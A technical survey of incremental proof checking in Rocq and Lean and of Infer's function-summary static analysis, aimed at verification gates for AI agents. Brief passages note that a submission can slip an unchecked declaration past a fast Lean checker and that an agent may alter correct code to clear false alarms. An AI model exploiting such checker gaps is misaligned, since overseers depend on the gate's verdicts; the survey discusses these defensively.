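Rocq's unit of reuse is the file. Its compiler turns each source file into a .vo file containing the definitions, statements and full proofs. The standard Makefile compares timestamps, so after any edit, even a new comment, it recompiles the file and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A fresh checkout contains no .vo files, so continuous integration usually has to compile everything from scratch.

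Since version 8.11 (2020), Rocq has also been able to compile only a file's interface. The option `-vos` writes the definitions and statements to a .vos file and skips proofs that end in `Qed`, which makes a proof opaque to later files. The option `-vok` then checks one file's proofs, using only the .vos files of its imports, and writes an empty .vok file to record success.

If three files each import the one before, and each has 10 seconds of definitions and statements and 50 seconds of proofs, ordinary compilation takes 180 seconds because each file has to wait for the previous one. With interfaces, Rocq first builds the three `.vos` files in 30 seconds and can then check all three files in parallel. The parallel step takes 60 seconds rather than 50 because `-vok` processes the statements again. This cuts the wait to 90 seconds but raises the total work from 180 seconds to 210. An agent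 that only needs to check whether its new statements make sense has an answer after 30 seconds.

Some proofs can't be postponed. A definition built by a proof script has to be available in full if later files compute with it. Lemmas in a Rocq section share assumptions, and Rocq normally has to run a lemma's proof to find out which ones it needs. The author can list them beforehand, but few projects do so throughout. In *piCoq*, Palmskog, Celik and Gligoric (2018) examined 260 Rocq projects of more than 10,000 lines and found that about 20 per cent could use an older form of postponed checking without changes.

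Interface-only compilation also omits some universe constraints, which keep Rocq's hierarchy of types consistent. Rocq has to check these constraints across the whole development, so a gate should base its final verdict on ordinary .vo files and use .vos and .vok files only in earlier rounds.

The language server coq-lsp, which connects Rocq to editors, caches the smallest unit, a single sentence (a command or proof step that ends in a full stop). It stores the result of each sentence under a key made from the sentence and the state before it.

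result(sentence, state before) = state after

Like Lean's snapshots, the table preserves the steps above an edit, but it also keeps results from earlier versions. If an agent changes the eighth step of a ten-step proof and then changes it back, the server can reuse the old results for that step and those after it. Changes to spacing don't invalidate these results. But a real change to a proof normally leads to a different state at the end, so the server reruns the rest of the file even if no later lemma uses that proof. By default the table is kept in memory, so a new process starts without it.

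### Selecting the affected proofs

Unlike these methods, iCoq, a research tool from 2017, rechecks only the proofs that an edit can affect, wherever they are in the project. Its developers, Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric, took the idea from regression test selection, which reruns only the tests that a code change could affect (*ICOQ*).

iCoq first compares a checksum of every file with the one from the previous revision. It then compiles the changed files and those that depend on them, leaving out opaque proofs, and computes a digest for every definition and statement. Rocq represents each of these as a tree, t, and the digest is

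H(t) = MD5(label of t, H(t₁), ..., H(tₙ))

where t₁ to tₙ are the branches directly below the top of the tree. If the tree mentions another definition, the digest includes only its name, and a dependency graph records the link. As with Boogie's checksums, comments and spacing have no effect. For an opaque proof, iCoq hashes the text of the script instead, because obtaining the finished proof would mean running it, which is the work that the tool is meant to avoid.

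iCoq finds the proofs that need checking by following the dependency graph from everything whose digest has changed. It runs each proof as a separate task. iCoq can determine which lemmas a proof used only after the proof finishes, so it updates the graph after each task for use in the next revision.

Palmskog and colleagues give an example with three files and five lemmas about lists. The arrows in this sketch lead from each lemma to what it uses:

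```
ListUtil.v:   remove_preserve     in_remove

Dedup.v:      remove_dedup        -> dedup, remove_preserve, in_remove

RemoveAll.v:  remove_all_in       -> remove_all, in_remove
              remove_all_preserve -> remove_all, remove_preserve
```

Here `dedup` and `remove_all` are functions, and the other names are lemmas. If somebody rewrites the proof of `in_remove` but keeps its statement, iCoq checks one proof. If the statement changes, for instance because two variables are swapped, iCoq checks three: `in_remove`, `remove_dedup` and `remove_all_in`. In both cases, the Makefile recompiles all three files and so checks all five proofs.

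The advantage disappears when somebody rewrites `dedup`. Only `remove_dedup` depends on it, and that is the only lemma in its file, so both methods check one proof on a developer's machine. In a fresh checkout, a file-based tool would also have to compile ListUtil.v, checking three proofs in total.

### What proof selection saved

Celik and colleagues ran iCoq on 112 revisions of seven projects, including 24 revisions of each of the three large ones. In continuous integration, where the alternative was a full check every time, iCoq was 9.6 times faster on Verdi (a framework for verifying distributed systems), 3.4 times faster on UniMath (a mathematics library) and 2.9 times faster on Flocq (a floating-point arithmetic library). Compared with the Makefile on a developer's machine, it was 2.6, 2.2 and 1.1 times faster, respectively.

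Sixteen of the 24 Verdi revisions required no proof checking, mostly because nothing relevant had changed, and on a developer's machine the Makefile handled nearly all of those as well as iCoq did. The difference is clearer in revisions that changed a few proofs in files that many others import. In one, iCoq checked three proofs in 10 seconds, whereas the Makefile took 1,352. iCoq saved little on a revision that affected 1,693 of 2,697 proofs, taking 1,170 seconds against the Makefile's 1,310. That revision and the initial full check account for three quarters of the time iCoq spent on Verdi in continuous integration.

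The successor tool, piCoq, combines selection with parallel checking. Palmskog and colleagues tested it on 132 revisions of six projects, using a machine with four cores. These are the total times in seconds for continuous integration:

| Project | Everything, one job | Affected files, four jobs | Affected proofs, one job | Affected proofs, four jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coquelicot | 1,807 | 1,052 | 733 | 480 |
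| Finmap | 647 | 274 | 259 | 160 |
| Flocq | 893 | 221 | 320 | 196 |
| Fomegac | 278 | 221 | 188 | 135 |
| Surface Effects | 8,713 | 8,656 | 4,116 | 2,352 |
| Verdi | 35,714 | 2,537 | 3,542 | 1,248 |

The largest speed-up between the first column and the last is 28.6 times, for Verdi. Proof selection alone made checking 10 times faster, and running four jobs made it another 2.8 times faster. On the other projects, four jobs made proof selection between 1.4 and 1.8 times faster. For a gate that already uses file selection and all four cores, a fairer comparison is between the second column and the last, where the speed-up ranges from 1.1 times for Flocq to 3.7 times for Surface Effects, a formalised programming language. Selecting files saved nothing on Surface Effects, and running several files at once barely helped, perhaps because most of its files depend on one another in a chain. Individual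 proofs did not have to wait for one another in this way.

### Why no current tool selects proofs

iCoq does not track changes to tactics that users write themselves. If an agent edits such a tactic, iCoq will not recheck an unchanged script that calls it, and the script may no longer work. Huch and Wenzel consider this a serious gap, since changes to the logic and its tools are hard to follow in a dependency graph. The theorem itself would usually still be true, because the earlier finished proof relied on definitions and statements that have not changed. But iCoq doesn't keep finished proofs, so a cold build could fail on a revision that the tool had passed. Celik and colleagues also list universe constraints and modules with parameters as cases that iCoq does not handle fully, and they offer no formal guarantee that it selects every affected proof.

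Both tools support only Coq 8.5, from 2016, and depend on its .vio files, an earlier kind of interface file that let users check a single proof by number. Huch and Wenzel's 2024 review of related work mentions no successor, and no maintained tool appears to select individual proofs for current versions of Rocq. The newer `-vok` option checks all the proofs in a file, so it would not be a direct replacement.

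Rocq projects also vary in how they are built, which makes a general tool harder to write. Huch and Wenzel cite a study by Reichel and colleagues in which 68 per cent of commits in open-source Rocq projects could not be built without problems. The task is easier for an agent's gate that serves one project with one fixed build process.

### Choosing the unit of reuse

The four units differ in what a single changed proof costs and in what the tool has to store:

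| Unit | Tool | Rechecked after one proof changes | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Isabelle's batch build | The session and all sessions above it | A few hashes and a heap image per session |
| File | Rocq with a standard Makefile | The file and all files that depend on it | A compiled file, with its timestamp |
| Proof | iCoq | That proof | A digest and a list of dependencies for every definition and lemma |
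| Sentence | coq-lsp | The changed sentence and, usually, the rest of the file | A prover state for each sentence, in memory |

coq-lsp checks sentence by sentence, the smallest unit, but it may still recheck more than iCoq because it follows the order of the file, while iCoq follows dependencies. An agent repairing one long proof gains more from coq-lsp, which keeps the steps that already work, whereas iCoq would rerun the whole proof.

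Finer tracking also adds time to every run. When a revision left Verdi's proofs untouched, the Makefile usually took about 0.2 seconds on a developer's machine to establish this, and iCoq took about 4. Running proofs as separate tasks adds substantial overhead if they are short. On Finmap, a library about finite sets, checking everything proof by proof took 1,377 seconds with one job, more than twice the 647 seconds for ordinary compilation. Proof selection saved more time than this overhead added, but it might not on a small project. Celik and colleagues found no significant savings on their four small projects, where checking everything was already fast.

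Palmskog and colleagues found that tracking individual proofs saved more time overall than tracking whole files. Research on ordinary tests had often found the reverse, because analyzing whole files took less time than analyzing individual methods. The finer tracking is more likely to save more time than it takes with proofs, because a proof in Verdi can run for a long time and its dependencies are easier to establish than those of a Java test.

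## Keeping the Lean checker loaded between AI proof attempts

Tracking individual proofs saves time in a large project, but many AI provers write only a short proof in a single file that imports Mathlib. Lean can often check such a proof in under a second, so most of the wait in T = S + aF is S, the time a new Lean process takes to load Mathlib.

AI provers also submit many attempts, and there are two ways to measure how quickly a checker handles them. For an agent repairing one proof, time-to-verdict matters most. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the verdicts on its attempts at many problems, each training step may have to wait for a thousand or more verdicts, so throughput, the number of checks that finish per hour, matters most. Some remedies improve one measure much more than the other.

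### How long Mathlib takes to load

Loading Mathlib can take much longer than the 13.5 seconds that Che and colleagues measured. In *Lean's I/O usage while using Mathlib*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, Kantorov (2025) reported that the import took 42 seconds on a cloud machine with a networked disk. After he moved Mathlib to the machine's temporary directory, it took 2 seconds. Lean made almost 88,000 requests for file information during one import. After seeing the logs, Ullrich agreed that these requests were a significant part of the delay. With 128 Lean processes running at once, the import took up to 20 minutes.

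A local disk is therefore the first fix to try when a gate's imports are slow. Even a 2-second import adds up if every check repeats it. Kantorov was considering 32 attempts at each of 1.8 million statements, and at 2 seconds per load, loading Mathlib separately for every attempt would take more than three and a half years of process time. Ullrich replied that people who train provers usually load the imports once per machine, in a single process.

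### Reusing a process that has loaded Mathlib

The usual way to keep the Lean checker loaded is to use a read-eval-print loop (REPL), a program that stays open and processes one submission after another. It imports Mathlib once, keeps the result in memory, and starts each new proof from there.

Kimina Lean Server, which Dos Santos and colleagues released in 2025, runs a pool of these processes behind a web interface. Shen and Shi (2026) describe its cache in *Keep the Proof State Live*. The cache is keyed on the import lines at the top of each submission. If a process has already loaded the same imports, Kimina sends the proof to that process. Otherwise, a process has to load them first. When the cache is full, Kimina discards the least recently used entry. Shen and Shi cite a 1.94-times speed-up for Kimina on NuminaMath-LEAN, a large collection of competition problems with Lean proofs, but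 they don't give the baseline.

LeanInteract, another tool from 2025, gives Python programs access to a REPL in much the same way. An agent can use it to keep Lean open on its own machine without running a server.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, report that importing Mathlib was the main bottleneck in checking proofs for their prover, DSP+. They changed their checker to reuse the import while still letting each proof choose its own namespaces (prefixes that Lean lets a file omit from names). This saved about 10 seconds per check on average, compared with the same system without reuse. With that saving, a proof that takes 1 second to check once Mathlib is loaded would be checked 11 times faster, but one that takes a minute would be checked only 1.17 times faster. A speed-up factor for a loaded process is therefore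 hard to interpret without knowing how long the proofs take.

### A separate process for each request

When one process checks many proofs, an attempt can affect later ones by changing a setting, using up memory or crashing the process. This is a serious risk when a model writes the input. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that keeps Mathlib loaded but runs every request in its own sandboxed process. Axiom Math, which develops AI provers, runs the service, which had handled more than 500 million requests by June 2026.

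A request to AXLE specifies one of 14 tools, a version of Lean with a matching version of Mathlib, and the code to process. AXLE runs the code in a sandbox that blocks network access and file writes. Any definitions or settings the code introduces disappear when the process ends, and a crash doesn't affect other requests. AXLE adds machines when the load stays high and queues requests during short bursts. It shares the queue fairly between users, so a training run that sends thousands of proofs can't block everyone else. If a worker crashes, AXLE retries the request.

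Xin and colleagues compared AXLE with Kimina and with starting Lean afresh for each proof. They checked 5,000 proofs of competition problems, eight at a time, on a machine with eight virtual processors:

| System | Median wait | 90th percentile | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process each time | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
| Kimina | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |

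All three systems gave the same verdict on every proof. Kimina reduced the median wait by a factor of 6.9 but only doubled throughput, from about 3,700 checks an hour to 7,700. Throughput rose less because it depends on the mean time per check, which slow proofs raise considerably. With eight checks running at once, the mean was 7.8 seconds for new processes and 3.8 for Kimina. Keeping Mathlib loaded cut both the median and the mean by about 4 seconds, which was most of the median but only half of the mean. The doubling is close to the factor of 1.94 that Shen and Shi cite, though the proofs and machines differ.

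For an agent that needs 16 turns, these medians add up to 82 seconds with new processes and 12 with Kimina. The 70 seconds saved may be small compared with the time the model spends writing. In training, doubling throughput halves the number of processors needed for the same number of checks.

AXLE's isolation adds about 0.3 seconds to the median wait and barely affects throughput. The measurements exclude network delay and time spent in AXLE's queue, so remote users wait somewhat longer.

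In a second experiment on the same machine, sending more requests at once eventually lengthened the wait without increasing throughput. With one request at a time, AXLE took a median of 0.96 seconds and completed 0.29 checks per second. With eight, the median rose only to 1.05 seconds, while throughput rose to 2.09 checks per second. With 16, throughput stayed at 2.09 but the median wait rose to 4.68 seconds, because there were twice as many requests as processors. A gate that serves agents should limit the number of checks it runs at once, even if its throughput hasn't fallen.

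AXLE accepts only a fixed import line for each environment, usually `import Mathlib`. Someone has to build and register a multi-file project before AXLE can use it. AXLE therefore suits self-contained proofs better than revisions to a library, where the imported files may have changed.

### Strict checks in the loop

AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compiles a submission and compares it with a separate file containing the original statement. It rejects unfinished proofs, declarations that Lean marks as unsafe, and any axiom other than three standard ones.

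To save time, `verify_proof` assumes that Lean's kernel has checked every declaration in the loaded environment. A submission can violate this assumption by running code that inserts an unchecked declaration. The stricter tools SafeVerify and Comparator guard against this by sending the declarations through the kernel again.

Xin and colleagues ran all three tools on 1,000 real requests. The median wait was 0.97 seconds for `verify_proof`, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for Comparator. By median wait, `verify_proof` was 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than Comparator. By throughput, it was only 4 and 17 times faster, again because a few slow proofs raised its mean time to about 9 seconds. SafeVerify and Comparator also reload the imports for every request, so their stricter checks account for only part of the difference.

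Comparator agreed with `verify_proof` on all 938 requests that it finished within the ten-minute limit. SafeVerify disagreed on seven, each time rejecting a sound proof because of the way Lean names private helper lemmas. Comparator and `verify_proof` both rejected 880 of the 938 requests, which is some evidence that `verify_proof` catches ordinary mistakes. They accepted only 58, so the sample is a weaker test of how often `verify_proof` wrongly rejects a good proof. Xin and colleagues note that an attacker can write a submission that only the stricter tools reject.

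An agent could use `verify_proof` between attempts and run Comparator only on the proof it finally submits. At the median times, 16 `verify_proof` checks and one Comparator run would take just under two minutes, compared with over 25 minutes for running Comparator on all 16 attempts.

### Several candidates in one file

A prover can also spread the start-up time over several proofs without keeping Lean running. VERITAS, the system that Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, describe, asks a language model for six ways to finish a proof and puts them all in one file. In outline, the file looks like this:

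```
import Mathlib

private theorem p0 : goal := by
  (steps already checked)
  (candidate 0)

private theorem p1 : goal := by
  (steps already checked)
  (candidate 1)
```

VERITAS runs Lean once on the whole file. Lean's messages include line numbers, so VERITAS can match each error to a candidate and to a step within it. A candidate with no messages has passed. If the only message is that some goals remain, VERITAS keeps the candidate as a valid partial proof and continues from there.

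On 20 theorems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, checking six candidate proofs of a theorem in one file was 5.9 times faster than checking them in six separate calls to Lean. With 16 candidates, it was 15.3 times faster. These figures measure the wait until every candidate for one theorem has a verdict.

The gains are close to the maximum possible, which reveals what the time went on. If start-up takes S and each candidate takes c, K separate calls take K(S + c) and one shared call takes S + Kc. The speed-up is

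K(S + c) / (S + Kc).

Both reported figures fit this formula when c is about 0.3 per cent of S. The separate calls therefore spent nearly all their time on start-up. A process that already had Mathlib loaded would also avoid most of that time, so combining the two methods would save little more than using either one alone.

Sharing a file also causes delays. VERITAS allows 90 seconds per call, so one slow candidate can use up the time for the whole batch. VERITAS then splits the batch and tries again, and a candidate that would have passed in a second may wait minutes for its verdict. Each copy of the theorem also repeats the steps Lean has already checked. If those steps take 10 seconds, six candidates take 60 seconds of work in total, although Lean can spread it over several processors.

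### Continuing from the unfinished point

Shen and Shi avoid repeating the earlier steps in provers that use a method called Draft, Sketch and Prove. A language model drafts an informal argument, then turns it into a Lean proof with gaps, each marked `sorry`. Their system tries seven standard tactics at every gap, so a sketch with five gaps leads to 35 attempts.

Lean's language server keeps snapshots for editing, but other programs can't start new proof attempts from them. Shen and Shi added three commands to the server. The first checks whether the server supports snapshots. The second takes the position of a gap in a proof, waits for Lean to elaborate the proof up to that point, and returns an identifier for the saved state. The third takes this identifier and a list of tactics, and runs each tactic from its own copy of the state.

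Copying the state takes little time or memory because most of it never changes. The loaded library takes up 2 to 4 gigabytes, but all attempts share one copy. Only the open goals need copying, and they usually take up a few kilobytes. On one simple theorem, the server ran all seven tactics in 0.58 seconds, whereas running them one after another would have taken 1.43 seconds.

Shen and Shi tested this on 45 hand-made sketches with one to five gaps, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Checking every attempt took an average of 140 seconds per sketch with snapshots and 1,995 seconds without them. The speed-up ranged from 5.6 to 50 times, with a median of 9.7. It grew with the number of attempts, from an average of 7.9 times for sketches with one gap to 29.8 times for those with five. Like the VERITAS figures, these measure the wait for all the attempts at one theorem. They do not show whether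 the prover solves more problems, because Shen and Shi wrote the sketches so that at least one tactic would fill each gap.

The baseline makes snapshots look better than they would against a typical AI prover's checker. It ran a full `lake build` for every attempt in a separate copy of the project, loading Mathlib each time and writing a compiled .olean file that nobody needed. By their estimate, the import alone took about 60 seconds. Memory also limited the laptop to about two builds at once. For one theorem with 35 attempts, Shen and Shi compare four methods:

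| Method | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full build per attempt, one at a time | 2,641 s | Measured |
| Mathlib kept loaded, two workers | about 330 s | Estimated |
| Snapshots, server restarted for each theorem | 133 s | Measured |
| Snapshots, server kept running | about 17 s | Estimated, not yet built |

Snapshots were 20 times faster than full builds, but they would be only about 2.5 times faster than a process that keeps Mathlib loaded. The smaller advantage depends on the laptop's small memory. By the same estimates, eight workers with Mathlib loaded would take 135 seconds, about as long as the snapshots.

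The slow import also accounts for part of the speed-up. If the import had taken 2 seconds, as it did for Kantorov after he moved the files, the 35 builds would have taken about 595 seconds and the snapshot run about 75, a speed-up of 8 times instead of 20.

Shen and Shi argue that snapshots help more on harder theorems, because Lean can take up to 735 seconds to elaborate a theorem as far as the gap. They did not measure this time but calculated it from the 11,127 seconds that 28 builds took, assuming two builds at a time and 60 seconds per import. Elaboration alone can't have taken 735 seconds, because the snapshot method also elaborates the theorem once, and Shen and Shi put that method's entire fixed overhead at between 78 and 235 seconds. A shortage of memory may have caused much of the delay, since two builds that need about 3 GB each leave little room on an 8 GB laptop.

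Trying a fixed list of tactics also doesn't require snapshots. Lean's `first` command tries several tactics in order and keeps the first that succeeds. VERITAS uses it to try many standard tactics in a single call. If a prover used `first` to try all seven tactics at each of the five gaps, one ordinary build could cover all 35 attempts. By Shen and Shi's figures, that build would take roughly 75 seconds.

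Snapshots should be more useful when a model chooses each tactic after seeing what the last one did, because nobody can list those tactics in advance. They also help when the steps before the gap are slow. But if a revision changes those steps, the server has to elaborate them again and take a new snapshot.

The new commands require a modified copy of Lean 4.25.1. An agent can search for a proof with the modified version, but a gate should check the finished proof with standard Lean.

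### More workers

When checking a large batch of proofs, adding machines stops helping sooner than one might expect. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover on batches of 1,024 proofs. A pool of 64 Lean workers, which already reused loaded environments, took about 420 seconds to check each batch, or 40 per cent of the training step.

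In a separate test, increasing the number of workers from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15 per cent, but increasing it from 64 to 96 raised throughput by less than 1 per cent. Milikic and colleagues suggest that the slowest checks determine how long a batch takes, because extra workers sit idle once the quick proofs are finished.

Their timings support this explanation. A batch took about 420 seconds with a limit of 60 seconds per proof, and about 90 seconds with a limit of 13. Both times are roughly seven times the limit, which is consistent with one worker hitting seven timeouts in a row. Each batch contained eight attempts at each of 128 problems, so this could happen if the same worker received all the attempts at a hard problem. In that case, shuffling the batch would help more than adding workers. A shortage of processors may also have contributed, since the machines that Milikic and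 colleagues describe for other tests had 64 and 72 processors.

The study also compared its pool with Kimina on 10,000 proofs. Kimina took 0.164 seconds per proof and the pool took 0.179, but the pool also checked that each proof kept its original statement. These figures are the total elapsed time divided by the number of proofs, so they measure throughput rather than the wait for a single verdict. With 64 workers running at once, an agent could wait about 10 seconds on average for each verdict even at 0.164 seconds per proof.

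### Shorter time limits

A shorter time limit keeps slow proofs from delaying a batch, but it leaves more proofs without a verdict. Two studies of reinforcement learning measured how this affects the resulting prover.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained a model with time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time and the model received too few rewards. The 15-second limit gave the best balance across two benchmarks, and 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that discarding slow proofs encourages the model to write short ones, which are less likely to contain errors. They measured how many problems the trained model solved, not throughput or time-to-verdict.

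Milikic and colleagues found that a shorter time limit during training made their prover less successful. It solved 62.4 per cent of miniF2F problems at the first attempt after training with a 60-second limit, but 59.8 per cent after training with a 13-second limit. The shorter limit reduced the time for each training step from 1,050 seconds to 720. The two studies used different models and machines, so their results don't support using one limit for every system.

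Whether a time limit on each check includes start-up can matter more than its length. In Xin and colleagues' comparison, the median check took 5.14 seconds with a new Lean process and 0.75 seconds with Kimina. A 5-second limit that included loading Mathlib would therefore have stopped more than half of the checks run in new processes, most of them checks of correct proofs. The time limit should start only after Mathlib has loaded.

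Milikic and colleagues also tried stopping the unfinished checks after about 90 seconds and using a neural network's predictions as the verdicts. The prover trained this way solved 62.2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, almost as many as with the 60-second limit. Such predictions may be acceptable for training, but a gate can't use them as verdicts, because the network wrongly accepted between 18 and 29 per cent of invalid proofs during training.

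A better option for a gate is to recheck undecided proofs with a longer time limit. Of 24,359 candidate proofs, Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 that had timed out. With a limit of 600 seconds, Lean reached a verdict on 797 and accepted 463 of those (58.1 per cent). A gate that treated every timeout as a refutation would reject these 463 correct proofs, about 1.9 per cent of all candidates. Running the second checks on separate workers would keep them from delaying verdicts on new revisions.

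## Analysing only what a code change affects

A gate can recheck a short Lean proof in full after every revision, but a company with tens of millions of lines of code can't wait for a full analysis after every change. Compositional static analysis limits the work by storing a description of each function and recomputing only the descriptions that a change requires. Another way to limit it is to compare the new version of the program with the old one and check only the differences.

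### Function summaries

Infer, a static analyser from Facebook (now Meta), checks for errors such as null-pointer accesses, memory leaks and data races. It works on ordinary code without written contracts because it computes a rough contract, called a function summary, for each function.

An engineering post by Facebook explains summaries with a bug that Infer found in the Android app of DuckDuckGo, a search engine. One method looks up a news feed in a database and returns null if there is no such feed. A second method reads the web address of whatever feed it receives, and crashes if it receives null. A third passes the result of the first straight to the second. In outline, Infer's summaries of the first two are:

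```
lookup(id):    requires a valid database
               returns null, or a valid feed
show(feed):    requires a valid feed
```

When Infer analyses the third method, it checks both possible results of the lookup. One is null, which doesn't satisfy what `show` requires, so Infer reports an error. It doesn't need to re-analyse the first two methods.

Infer works through the call graph from the bottom up, as Blackshear, Distefano and Villard, in *Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI*, explain. It analyses each function after the functions it calls, and repeats the analysis of mutually recursive functions until their summaries stop changing. In outline,

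summary(f) = analyse(body(f), summary(g) for every g that f calls)

A summary doesn't depend on who calls the function, so Infer can store it and use it at every call.

The formula resembles Boogie's dependency checksums, but summaries are less stable than hand-written contracts. Infer derives a procedure's summary from its body, so editing the body may change the summary and therefore the results for every caller. Early cutoff is possible only if the new summary is identical to the old one.

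### How Infer finds a missing precondition

To summarise a function before seeing its callers, an analyser has to work out what the function needs from them. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), describe Infer's original method, bi-abduction. It uses separation logic, in which A * B means that memory divides into two separate parts, one described by A and the other by B. At each call, Infer knows some facts A about memory, and the callee's summary requires B. Infer then looks for an M and an F such that

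A * M entails B * F

Here M is the missing precondition, the memory that the call needs but the preceding code has not provided. F is the frame, the rest of the memory, which the callee leaves untouched.

O'Hearn, one of Infer's developers, works through an example in his keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*. In outline, the code is:

```
void p(item *y) {
    item *x = new_item();    // x points to 0
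    item *z = new_item();    // z points to 0
    foo(x, y);               // requires two separate lists,
    foo(x, z);               // leaves one list at x
}
```

Let x ↦ 0 stand for a memory cell at x that contains 0, and list(x) for a linked list that starts at x. For the first call to `foo`, Infer has to solve

x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0 * M entails list(x) * list(y) * F

The cell at x counts as a list with one item, so only the list at y is missing, and M is list(y). Nothing in `p` creates that list, so Infer adds it to the precondition of `p`. The first call does not use the cell at z, so F is z ↦ 0.

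After the call, list(x) * z ↦ 0 describes the memory. The second call requires exactly this, so M and F are both empty this time. The finished summary of `p` requires a list at y and leaves a list at x. Because frames keep unrelated memory out of the summary, it stays small and applies wherever a caller can supply the list at y.

### Whether Infer analyses unchanged callers again

Calcagno and colleagues describe how Facebook used stored summaries in 2015. A full analysis every night, which could take over four hours, filled a database with summaries. When a programmer submitted a change for review, Infer used these summaries and analysed only the functions that the change modified "and functions depending on them", which by this account included unchanged callers.

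Later documentation describes a narrower analysis. In the engineering post, Infer's reactive mode translates and analyses only the changed file. Infer's *Recommended flow for CI*, the guide for the current version, tells users to list the files that differ from the main branch and start the analysis from those files. Infer can then analyse the functions that the changed code calls, but the guide includes no step for analysing callers in other files. A separate option in Infer's manual deletes every stored summary that depends directly or indirectly on a changed procedure, so that later runs don't use outdated summaries, but it then exits without analysing anything.

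A bug that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows what an analysis that starts from the changed files could miss. The file apps/ca.c used the result of a time function without checking for null. The null came from another file, several calls further down, and the full error trace went through eight procedures in six files. Suppose the lowest function had never returned null until an AI model edited it to do so on failure. The edited file would look fine on its own, and the new crash would be in apps/ca.c, which nobody had touched, so the analysis would not report it. If the model had instead added the unchecked call to apps/ca.c, Infer would have analysed that file and could have found the error.

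Reporting rules may hide the same bugs even when the analysis covers them. *Continuous Reasoning*, a blog summary of a 2018 paper by O'Hearn, describes Infer's default as "lean reporting", which shows only new errors in changed files.

Nobody appears to have published how many bugs are missed this way. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than half of the fixes in some categories, including null-pointer errors and data races, were for bugs that involved several procedures. But this covers only bugs that Infer reported and developers fixed, so it is weak evidence about the bugs Infer missed. A gate can reduce the number missed by adding the callers' files to the list that Infer starts from, or by running a full analysis before it merges the change.

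### How much time this saves

Facebook's engineers timed Infer on OpenSSL, which then had over 300,000 lines in 700 files. Translating the code into Infer's internal language took 5 minutes, and analysing it on one processor took another 22. After they added a missing null check to apps/ca.c, Infer translated and analysed the changed file in 41 seconds, about 40 times faster than the 27-minute full run.

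This speed-up depends less on which edit is made than the proof tools' speed-ups do. If Infer analysed only the changed file, an edit to a function with hundreds of callers would take it about as long as an edit to a function with none. A change that affects many callers makes Dafny or Lean take longer, whereas it can leave Infer analysing a smaller share of the affected code.

Programmers at Facebook waited much longer than 41 seconds. Distefano and colleagues give an average target of 15 to 20 minutes per change, which includes checking out the repository, building the change, and analysing an earlier version for comparison. A full run could take more than an hour, depending on the app. In T = S + aF, checkout and building belong to S. They probably account for much of the 15 minutes, so a faster analysis alone would not have shortened the wait in proportion.

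Summaries can also make a full analysis fast enough for code review. Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security bugs in its server code, tracks untrusted input from function to function. It analyses more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server, because it visits each method only a few times and can process many methods in parallel.

### Why programmers fixed some reports and ignored others

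When Facebook first deployed Infer in 2014, it ran the analysis on its Android code overnight. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed most likely to be able to fix it. Almost nobody acted on them, although the team believed fewer than 20 per cent were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the reported issues. Distefano and colleagues stress that the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same in both cases.

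The overnight sample was small, but chance can't explain the difference. If developers tended to fix 70 per cent of such reports, they would be extremely unlikely to fix almost none out of 20 or more.

It's less clear how much of the difference came from faster reports. The developers gave two explanations. A report about old code forced them to drop their current task and recall another one, whereas a comment during review concerned code they were already thinking about. It was also hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, since that person might have left the company, while a comment on a new change went to its author automatically.

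The bugs also differed, because the overnight list covered existing code and the review comments covered only new issues. Old bugs may have seemed less urgent because the app had been running with them for some time. The comments were also harder to ignore because reviewers could see them. Even if a list of old bugs had arrived within seconds, developers might have fixed almost none of them. Facebook changed all these things at once, so the 70 per cent figure is evidence for reporting new problems during review, not for speed alone.

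Other results in the same article complicate the comparison. RacerD, Infer's analysis for data races, had a fix rate of roughly 50 per cent during review, so the rate depends on the kind of bug. Close to 80 per cent of Zoncolan's reports led to action, although the largest group of those bugs came from periodic analyses of the whole codebase. Security engineers went through the resulting lists as part of their job and passed the real problems on to the product teams, so long lists can work if somebody has time set aside for them. Review still caught more of the severe bugs, with 211 in six months compared with 122 from the full analyses.

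Most of the developers' reasons don't apply to an AI author. An agent has no other task to put aside, and a gate can send it any report at any time. If the agent's session has ended, a new one has to reread the relevant code, but that takes minutes of computation instead of an afternoon of a programmer's time. Nobody has to persuade the agent to act on a warning either, because the gate can block the merge until the warning is gone.

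False alarms may do more harm with AI agents, however, because an agent that must clear every warning may alter correct code to do so, whereas a programmer who recognises a false alarm can ignore it. Reporting only new issues gives the agent fewer chances to change code unrelated to its task, which is a different benefit from the one at Facebook. Speed still matters when an agent is waiting to revise its code. But none of Facebook's fix rates measure how AI authors respond, so they are no basis for expecting 70 per cent, or any other particular figure, from agents.

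### Infer and CodeQL in 2026

According to the release notes for Infer 1.3.0, published in May 2026, the developers removed the bi-abduction analysis described above in favour of Pulse, a newer analysis of memory and values. Pulse still uses function summaries, but its basic approach is under-approximation, which means it explores only some of the paths through a program and tries to report errors that can really happen on them. The release also adds an option to combine this with over-approximation, which covers more behaviours than the program really has.

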